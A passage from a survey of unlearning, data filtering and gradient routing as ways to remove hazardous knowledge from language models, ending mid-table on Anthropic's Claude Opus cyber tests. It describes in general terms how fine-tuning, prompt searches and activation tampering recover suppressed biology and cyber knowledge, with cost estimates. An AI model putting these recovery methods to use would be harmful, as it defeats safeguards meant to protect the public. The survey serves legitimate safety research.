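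Accuracy fell far more than average on subjects close to the forget set. Two of the models dropped to about the guessing rate on ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, so the training did little to help the models distinguish harmless virology from hazardous virology. They had also collected harmless biology papers, but didn't use them as the retain set because RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set.

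*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word from the forget set can make models unlearned this way misbehave on a harmless question. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods like RMU for disturbing activations indiscriminately, even though the knowledge to be forgotten overlaps with the knowledge to be kept inside the model.

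### What a guessing-level score leaves open

A WMDP score depends on which of four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. If the later layers receive scrambled activations, the model will answer badly even when the knowledge is still in its parameters. RMU alters only three layers, and Li and colleagues themselves suggest it may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

Probes trained to find hidden knowledge in the activations of a model unlearned with RMU did only slightly better than guessing. An automatic search for prompts got the original Yi-34B to answer two hazardous questions in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Although probes had found hidden knowledge in the chess model Maia-2, their failure here reveals little about what remains in the parameters, because RMU scrambles the activations that probes read.

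However, when Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. They designed RMU for models that stay on the provider's computers, where the provider can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning by a customer. They say it doesn't protect a model with published weights.

We can't tell from the fine-tuning result alone whether the knowledge survived unlearning, because the forget set contains relevant knowledge that fine-tuning could have taught the model again.

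### Separating recovery from reteaching

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining a different history. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final parameters should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

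I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ stands for the trained parameters, U(θ) for the parameters after unlearning, and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

To estimate how much information remains, Deeb and Roger collected facts that couldn't be inferred from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. They split the facts into five groups of 157 and made Meta's Llama 3 8B unlearn all five. Then they fine-tuned it on four groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. The four groups contain no clues to the fifth, so high accuracy on the fifth suggests that the facts were suppressed rather than removed, as in the botany example.

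The researchers tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. They also unlearned the facts as plain sentences but tested them as multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact in every format. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

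The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on the years, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. This measure gives some credit for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a model with no knowledge left would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which still keeps 81% of the original model's lead over guessing.

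Stronger unlearning did not remove the targeted facts. Even when RMU was so strong that the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, fine-tuning still brought back most of the forgotten years.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these was under 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, not far above chance, but it stayed high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are superficial and easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues found for skills learned that way. Some tests of unlearning use invented facts that the model has just been taught, which probably makes a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

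The test can show that knowledge has survived but can't prove that it is gone. If a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network, relearning one fact might not recover another. Deeb and Roger tried a milder case, training a model to hide some invented birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning quickly brought it back to 83%.

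### How little it takes

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning with refusal training. They used the RMU version of Zephyr-7B released by Li and colleagues. They also trained one version with DPO to refuse questions on the hazardous subjects and another with negative preference optimization (NPO), a general unlearning method. To detect knowledge that a refusal would hide, they treated the most probable answer letter as the model's answer, even if it would have refused.

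The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology, and versions treated with RMU, NPO or refusal training scored between 27.9% and 29.9%. Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned each of the three on ten examples from the retain set, which by design contains none of the hazardous knowledge. Scores rose to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for refusal training and 52.7% for NPO. With 1,000 examples, all three recovered fully. RMU was therefore slightly less durable than refusal training with ten examples, and no more durable with 1,000.

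The researchers also got 64.7% from the RMU version without fine-tuning or otherwise changing its parameters, by altering its activations while it ran. Adding text before the question instead raised the score to 53.9%. They found this text with a computer search that they had adapted to RMU. Li and colleagues had tried a similar, standard search without success, so their failure was weak evidence that the cap would hold. Such a search needs access to the weights, which people who use a model through a company's website don't have.

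Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against five ways of searching for better prompts and six ways of tampering with the weights or activations. The table gives WMDP biology scores for some of the methods. The last column is a rating out of 10 for the model's conversation before any tampering.

| Method | After unlearning | Best result from prompts | Best result from tampering | Conversation |
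|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. Some of their fine-tuning used biology papers that could have taught the model relevant facts, but 16 steps is very little training, and Deeb and Roger's results make recovery of existing knowledge the more likely explanation. On this evidence, these methods suppress knowledge from pretraining without removing it.

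Suppression could still be useful to a developer who keeps the weights private. None of the five prompt searches got an unlearned model above 39%, so someone limited to prompts would have recovered fairly little. The result for RMU in Łucki and colleagues' study suggests a search designed for a particular unlearning method would do better.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

TAR, the exception in the table, is a method that Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed for published models. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. At each step of training, the developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model on the hazardous subject and checks how well the attack worked. The developer then adjusts the parameters from before the attack so that the same attack would work less well.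 If θ stands for those parameters and attack(θ) for the result of the simulated fine-tuning, training minimises

λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_TR is low when the model is still bad at the hazardous subject after the attack, L_retain is low when its other abilities are intact, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two aims.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When L_TR rewarded a high prediction loss after the attack, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the attacker soon recovered. When it rewarded uncertain predictions instead, the resistance lasted through the whole simulated attack.

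Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which they had not used in training, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps. Their main comparison with other methods averages over these attacks, which can hide the failures that matter most for a cap. If 24 attacks leave a model scoring 25% and two restore it to 65%, the average is only 28%, but a person who tries all 26 gets a model that scores 65%.

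TAR did have failures of this kind. According to Lee and colleagues, a few attacks in its developers' own results recovered the knowledge completely. Deeb and Roger identify parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters, as one weak spot. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three of the original tests and also recovered most of the knowledge.

TAR's damage to other skills makes its remaining resistance to relearning hard to interpret, because a model that can barely hold a conversation may learn anything slowly. Lee and colleagues did not find TAR settings that preserved reasonable general performance in the time they spent on it.

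*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that several defences against fine-tuning also fail against simpler attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

### Neurons that hide the answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models to see why forgotten facts return so easily. They measured each neuron's influence on the right answer as

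A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation, P is the probability of the right answer, and ∂P/∂h is the rate at which P changes as h increases. A neuron with a positive A supports the right answer, and one with a negative A works against it. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive influences should shrink. With most of the methods they tested, the negative influences grew by much more than the positive ones shrank. The neurons that carried the fact were largely intact, and training had turned other neurons against them. Yang and colleagues call these spurious unlearning neurons.

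Their own method, SSIUU, is gradient difference with a penalty for changing negative influences, so training has to weaken the positive ones instead. They tested it on facts about celebrities in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. SSIUU and the older methods all reduced accuracy on the forget set to zero. They then fine-tuned each model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on others. Accuracy rose to 68% after gradient ascent, 53% after RMU, 18% after NPO and 15% after SSIUU. Accuracy on retained facts was 85% with SSIUU and 89% in the original model.

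These results are promising, but they seem to rest on very few questions, because many of the percentages match simple fractions such as 13/19 and 4/27. In a second model, Qwen 2.5, accuracy after SSIUU was 5% when the researchers fine-tuned on a tenth of the facts but 29% when they used three tenths. SSIUU seems to weaken the stored facts more than older methods do, but nobody has shown that it removes them.

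### Copying the model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues asked whether unlearning would last if it made a model behave as though it had never learned the skill. They trained one model on English alone, then trained a bilingual model to copy the first model's predictions on English and Korean text. The two models then behaved almost identically. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The models' parameters therefore differed in a way that no test of their answers could have revealed.

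They also trained a third model, which started from random parameters, to copy the oracle. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle itself. Training one model, the student, to copy the predictions of another, the teacher, is called *distillation*, and companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. A student that starts from random parameters has no hidden Korean to recover, and it can learn only what the teacher's predictions contain.

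A developer normally has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed performance on the forget set with gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU, then distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialised one of the same size. Every student relearned the lost ability much more slowly than its teacher, and some relearned it nearly as slowly as the oracle. Deeb and Roger had criticised tests of relearning time because nobody knows how long relearning should take if the knowledge is gone, but the oracle's relearning time provides that baseline.

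The relearning tests were demanding for models of this size. Each ran for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean, at ten learning rates, and the researchers kept the best result at each point. Of the unlearning results here, this one comes closest to removal. But the models were tiny, with 100 million parameters for the language experiment and 300 million for arithmetic.

Starting from random parameters costs about as much as pretraining the model again. To reduce the cost, the researchers damaged the unlearned model only partly and let distillation repair it. They call the method UNDO. If m is the share of damage, s the scale of the noise and N a set of random numbers, then

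damaged parameters = (1 − m) × unlearned parameters + m × s × N

The model is unchanged when m = 0 and completely random when m and s are both 1. More damage made the lost ability slower to relearn but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires a decision about every document.

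The results were weaker on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and used WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge. The knowledge became harder to relearn, but MMLU scores fell from 55% to 49% at m = 0.25. At m = 0.6, the level they had used for the small models, the repaired model scored 25% on MMLU, the guessing rate. Other methods had a similar trade-off between durability and general ability.

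The researchers blame too little training. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion used in its pretraining. The small language model had needed about 35% of its pretraining data at m = 0.6, which for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times as many as they used. A large company could afford that, particularly if it planned to distil the model anyway, but nobody has yet shown that the small-model result holds at that scale.

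### Facts and skills

A single fact is a clear target for unlearning. A developer can put a date such as 1948 in a forget set, and a model that really loses the date can't work it out from other knowledge. A skill such as arithmetic or programming consists of many facts and habits, many of which harmless skills also depend on.

In Lee and colleagues' small models, this overlap made unlearning do more damage to skills the model was meant to keep. Maximum entropy made the model very bad at Korean and hardly affected its English. The same method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, but it also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. RMU, at the setting the researchers chose, lowered addition and subtraction to 61.5%. A model that can still add could also recover some multiplication by working out 6 × 7 as a sum of six sevens.

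Hacking overlaps with ordinary programming and with defending computer systems. Li and colleagues warn that unlearning cybersecurity may harm defenders as much as attackers, and in their own tests RMU lowered the three models' scores on ordinary computer security by 20 to 38 points. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability. WMDP also tests mainly knowledge. A model that can no longer recall the names and uses of hacking tools might still work out an attack using its general programming skill and a manual.

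Unlearning is also harder to test for skills. Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based questions from WMDP because training on some would help a model answer the rest. They see no easy way to divide a skill like coding into independent parts, so their method can't tell whether retraining recovers the skill or teaches it again. Comparing the model with an oracle, a model trained from scratch without the skill, avoids this problem, as Lee and colleagues showed with multiplication. But for a large model, training an oracle is the expense that developers mainly use unlearning to avoid.

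## Filtering training data and isolating knowledge

A developer who has not yet pretrained a model can use the oracle itself as the product. *Data filtering* removes documents on a subject before pretraining, so the model never learns from them. The developer has to pay for pretraining anyway, so the main extra cost is finding the documents.

Filtering a fact out of the training data should prevent prompts, jailbreaks and altered activations from recovering it, because they can bring out only what the model's parameters already hold. This protection fails if the filter misses documents containing the fact, if the model can infer it from other training data, or if someone supplies it in a prompt or by fine-tuning.

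### The Deep Ignorance models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on a full collection of documents and the others on filtered versions. The filtering was meant to exclude the kind of biology that the WMDP questions test.

The filter has two stages. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a simple text search checked every training document for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few terms to need another check. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then judge the rest by their content. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

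The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the text search had flagged. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining (500 billion tokens) and 9.4% in a final part with more specialised material (50 billion tokens). A weaker version used the classifier in the final part and removed 5.0% of the documents there. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once so that every model's training came to 550 billion tokens.

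The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, but that test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the option whose text it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

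On this second version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, an unlearning method also called representation rerouting, lowered scores more than filtering did. The researchers saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

Filtering had a much larger advantage under fine-tuning. The researchers trained the models on hazardous biology documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted relearning better than the unlearned ones in every test. Earlier defences added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, as one would expect if the skill had only been suppressed, but it left the filtered models' biology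 scores unchanged.

305 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.06% of the model's pretraining data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50, and that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect that collecting good text on a truly dangerous subject would be harder than running the training, but they did not measure how hard.

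Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information alone explains the slow relearning (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*). In short tests, they reversed which of the *Deep Ignorance* models learned faster without changing either model's answers before the training.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. In the closed-book version, the prompt contained only the question. In the open-book version, it also contained the summary, which made the answer easy to find. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could still use information in the prompt, even though they lacked facts about biology.

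By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, these models still don't possess the knowledge, because the prompt supplies it, as the French–English dictionary does in their example. This distinction offers little reassurance to a developer worried about misuse. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could find and read the same documents without the model, so the model would add little. Their reply seems right for a single fact in a single summary, but it is less convincing for a model that can read hundreds of papers and combine them.

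Circuit breaking partly closed this gap. Models with circuit breaking, whether filtered or not, resisted answering the open-book questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking also held up better than filtering alone when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers, or when the researchers altered the activations. No defence or combination withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book prompt. Presumably the fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplied the facts that the filter had kept out of the training data.

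The researchers also tried to replace the missing facts with false ones. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the rewritten papers into the last part of training. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess better.

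### Finding the right text to remove

In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) searched the company's pretraining data for documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six classifiers on artificial test documents. The best was a large model given written instructions, but it cost too much to run on the whole collection, so they used a small fine-tuned model that did nearly as well.

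The filter reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model did poorly on these questions, so the result is weak evidence of how much a filter would limit a strong model. Scores for prose, programming, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisy, better at some filter settings and worse at others. The researchers did not test whether prompting or fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

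A classifier that scores well in tests can still fail as a filter. The large classifier scored highest on artificial documents, but when the researchers used it to double-check documents flagged by the small one, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. The artificial documents evidently differed from real ones.

A developer can remove more documents by lowering the classifier's threshold, but can measure the model's score only after pretraining it on the documents that remain. A developer who wanted a score of exactly 50% might need several pretraining runs to find the right threshold, or would have to extrapolate from smaller models.

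Companies have published few details of the filters they use. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, called the large AI companies extremely secretive about pretraining.

A filter that classifies whole documents must either discard a harmless article that contains a few dangerous sentences or keep those sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages, although its training data was meant to be in English. They therefore classified every token separately. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but training ignores how well the model predicts them. In another, a placeholder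 replaces them.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject that the model should keep. Filtering out individual tokens damaged medical skill as much as filtering out whole documents did, but damaged biology less. Filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no visible loss in science and other subjects outside biology and medicine.

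Mistakes in the labels weakened the filter considerably. Even the best classifier's labels differed from the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when the researchers deliberately added more errors, the models learned much more medicine. A developer can compensate by removing anything that might be medical, but the model then loses some of its other knowledge too.

### Sending a subject to its own parameters

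Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, when set to catch 98% of its targets, was wrong about 56% of the documents it flagged. *Gradient routing* is meant to tolerate such errors better. The model trains on text about the unwanted subject, but this training mainly changes a reserved set of parameters that the developer can delete later.

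After each batch of text, training computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased. In the simplest form of training,

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

A parameter doesn't change if the developer sets its gradient to zero. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the technique of zeroing different gradients for different kinds of text, so that each kind changes only its own part of the network.

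Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. In one experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to isolate biology. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. They then treated text in three ways, depending on its label:

| Training text | Parameters used for prediction | Parameters that change |
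|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as another subject | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For biology articles, the program computes every gradient as usual, then sets those of the general parameters to zero. For a tenth of the other articles, it switches off the reserved parameters so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. It treats the remaining articles as unlabelled. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes whatever they had learned.

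Unlabeled biology text can change any parameter. But the reserved parameters are already good at predicting biology, so the model relies on them for this text and they receive much of the update. *Gradient Routing* calls this effect absorption.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, from which they wanted to remove Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same fifth would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

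The method makes training less efficient. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the fully trained model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through training. On Wikipedia, selective masking needed 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. But the model ended up worse at biology, as intended, than one trained without biology articles, and even worse than one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science articles.

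### What relearning costs

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on biology until the models matched one trained on all the data. The selectively masked model and the model with the strictest filter each needed 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the amount in the original training text (about 137 million). A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. The masking and filtering results are among the closest so far to removing the knowledge.

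Filtering had a much smaller advantage in other tests. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took 13 times fewer tokens than undoing the strongest token filter, but only 1.5 times fewer than undoing an ordinary document filter. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also left medicine out of training, and their filtered billion-parameter model caught up after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel.

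A model counted as having caught up when it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. Both models had trained on educational web pages, so some of the quick improvement probably came from learning how medical papers are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already trained on the kind of articles used in the test, so the filtered model had a higher standard to meet. Estimates of how much training a model needs to relearn filtered knowledge are therefore hard to compare across studies, and a developer who quotes one should also state what counted as recovery.

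Glarou and Jaggi mainly aimed to make relearning slower than filtering alone can. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining on filtered text, they took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million medical tokens each model needed to catch up.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression during pretraining |
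|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining made the largest model about 20 times slower to relearn than filtering alone, while RMU after pretraining made it only about 1.5 times slower. General performance hardly changed. Performance in biology fell more, though most of that drop also occurred with filtering alone. The researchers used somewhat different settings for the largest model, so the last step of the trend is less certain. Two million tokens is still very little text for anyone who has the weights.

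### A full and a reduced model from one run

Before deleting the reserved parameters, a developer can save a copy of the model. One training run then yields a full model with knowledge of the subject and a reduced one without it. To get both by filtering, a developer would have to pretrain two models, or train the filtered one further on the removed text. Rathi and Radford think this further training would be reasonably cheap.

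Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. If h is the input to this part of a layer, the output is

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a sensitive subject always updates that subject's module, and updates the rest of the model only some of the time. In the main experiment this happened for half of the batches. A higher share makes the model better at the subject but isolates it less. During training on general text, a random module is sometimes on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

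Roland and colleagues tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of the four subjects. Switching off a module reduced performance on its subject nearly as much as leaving the subject out of training. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and the model handled virology as well with only the virology module on as with all four. Small add-ons trained onto a filtered model instead worked about as well one at a time but interfered with each other when combined.

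When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, GRAM isolated the subjects much better than filtering did, which agrees with what Shilov and colleagues found. GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas a model that had unlearned the subjects through the maximum-entropy method regained almost all of the missing ability. The fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a better-equipped adversary to recover part of the missing ability even from filtered models. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

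### Larger models

Several studies from 2026 found that leaving data out of training has a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with their strongest token filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For a document filter, the figure was about 1/30. Both gaps grew steadily with model size, starting from 61 million parameters. Roland and colleagues also found that the effects of filtering and GRAM grew with model size between 50 million and 5 billion parameters.

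These comparisons are all with unfiltered models of the same size, and larger unfiltered models are also better than smaller ones. In absolute terms, Roland and colleagues' larger filtered models were still better at the missing subject than their smaller ones. Maiwald and colleagues measured how much both filtered and unfiltered models improve with size, using protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data that left out all proteins from viruses. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones, on a scale where 0 is no agreement with laboratory measurements and 1 is perfect agreement. On other proteins, the two kinds of model improved equally.

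A developer who wants to hold a skill at a fixed level can't rely on the same filter for each new generation of models. The filtered model falls further behind the unfiltered one with each generation, but its skill may still rise past the chosen level.

Relearning also took more computation in larger protein models. Recovering the lost performance at filling in viral sequences took 4.1 to 4.6 quintillion operations in a model with 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 quintillion in one with 3 billion. Even the higher figure comes to only about $80 of computing time. As a share of the pretraining data, the amount of data needed for relearning rose with model size in Maiwald and colleagues' study but fell in Rathi and Radford's. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which may explain some of the difference.

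### Rebuilding what is absent

Leaving out a subject does little if the remaining text teaches most of it. Roland and colleagues also trained small models on children's stories, some without stories on certain topics. A filtered model that had read no stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training. GRAM with its deadline module off matched an ordinary model 61% of the way through. Stories about deadlines share their grammar, vocabulary and most of their plots with other stories, so a model can predict them fairly well without having seen any.

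Facts such as dates have few neighbours of this kind, so a filter should work best on them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, better than general tendencies such as producing toxic text. They tested models from earlier research whose training text had been filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and found that these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune towards harmful behaviour.

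A model that reasons well could also derive missing facts from related ones, and none of these experiments tests this properly. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have, and its makers stopped training it once it reached 50% on an easily gamed test. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering might reverse at some size, if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses or from a handful supplied by a search tool. O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in a forum post that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve.

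Rathi and Radford still see a use for filtering in that case, at least for models that stay on the developer's computers. A model that lacks the knowledge would have to work it out at length in its written reasoning, which would give a safeguard classifier much more text in which to detect the attempt.

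## Withholding practice in one skill: hacking and the Claude Opus models

Besides filtering what a model reads, developers choose what it practises after pretraining, when they have it attempt tasks such as repairing a program and reward the attempts that work. A developer could leave out one kind of task in the hope that the model stays weak at it. Anthropic reported doing this with hacking for two Claude models it released in 2026, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the skill still rose in its tests.

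Earlier that spring, Anthropic had restricted access to another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic sells the Opus models to the public.

### What Anthropic disclosed

The first sign of the policy came with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning efforts to lower the model's cyber skills more than its other skills. The company did not describe the efforts there or say whether they had worked. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, wrote of "new techniques", and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic "deliberately throttles" these skills. Both claimed more than Anthropic's sentence, which mentions only experiments.

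The scores don't show whether the experiments worked. Opus 4.7 was better at programming than Opus 4.6, scoring 64.3% to its 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws from short descriptions, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. Opus 4.6 scored 67%, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber results for Mythos Preview. But figures published at different times may come from different test set-ups, so the improvement may not be real. No one outside Anthropic knows how high Opus 4.7 would have scored without the experiments.

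Anthropic described a simpler policy for the next two models. It said in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July, that it had intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8 in May.

Anthropic did not define a cyber task, and repairing a crash is ordinary software work that also teaches something about attacking programs. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a document on the model's training and tests, that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cyber tasks, but this doesn't rule out training on tasks that happened to involve security. The company mentions filtering the training data only in general terms. If writing about hacking stayed in the data, Opus 5 could have read a great deal about the subject without practising it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, lists the model's parameter count, architecture,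 training data and methods as undisclosed.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw, for example to run the attacker's commands on someone else's computer. Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills, and the tests in the Opus 5 system card measure different mixes of the two. Anthropic ran these tests with the model's safeguards off, so the scores reflect the model's skill rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

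Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test requires the model to find a flaw without hints and then exploit it. The test gives the model about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. The model scores 0.2 for crashing the program through a memory error, more for each further degree of control, and 1.0 for a complete exploit.

The other tests mainly measure what a model can do with a flaw or a network it is given. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed program and the patch that fixes it, and automatic checks award up to 16 flags for steps towards a complete exploit. The Firefox test supplies crashes that an earlier Claude model found in version 147, sorted into 50 categories. The model tries each category five times, for a total of 250 trials, and has to copy a secret to a place it shouldn't be able to reach. Anthropic removed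 some of the browser's normal defences for this test.

CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack and recover from its mistakes. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview at cyber tasks but far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. The last column shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 Opus 5 closed.

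| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
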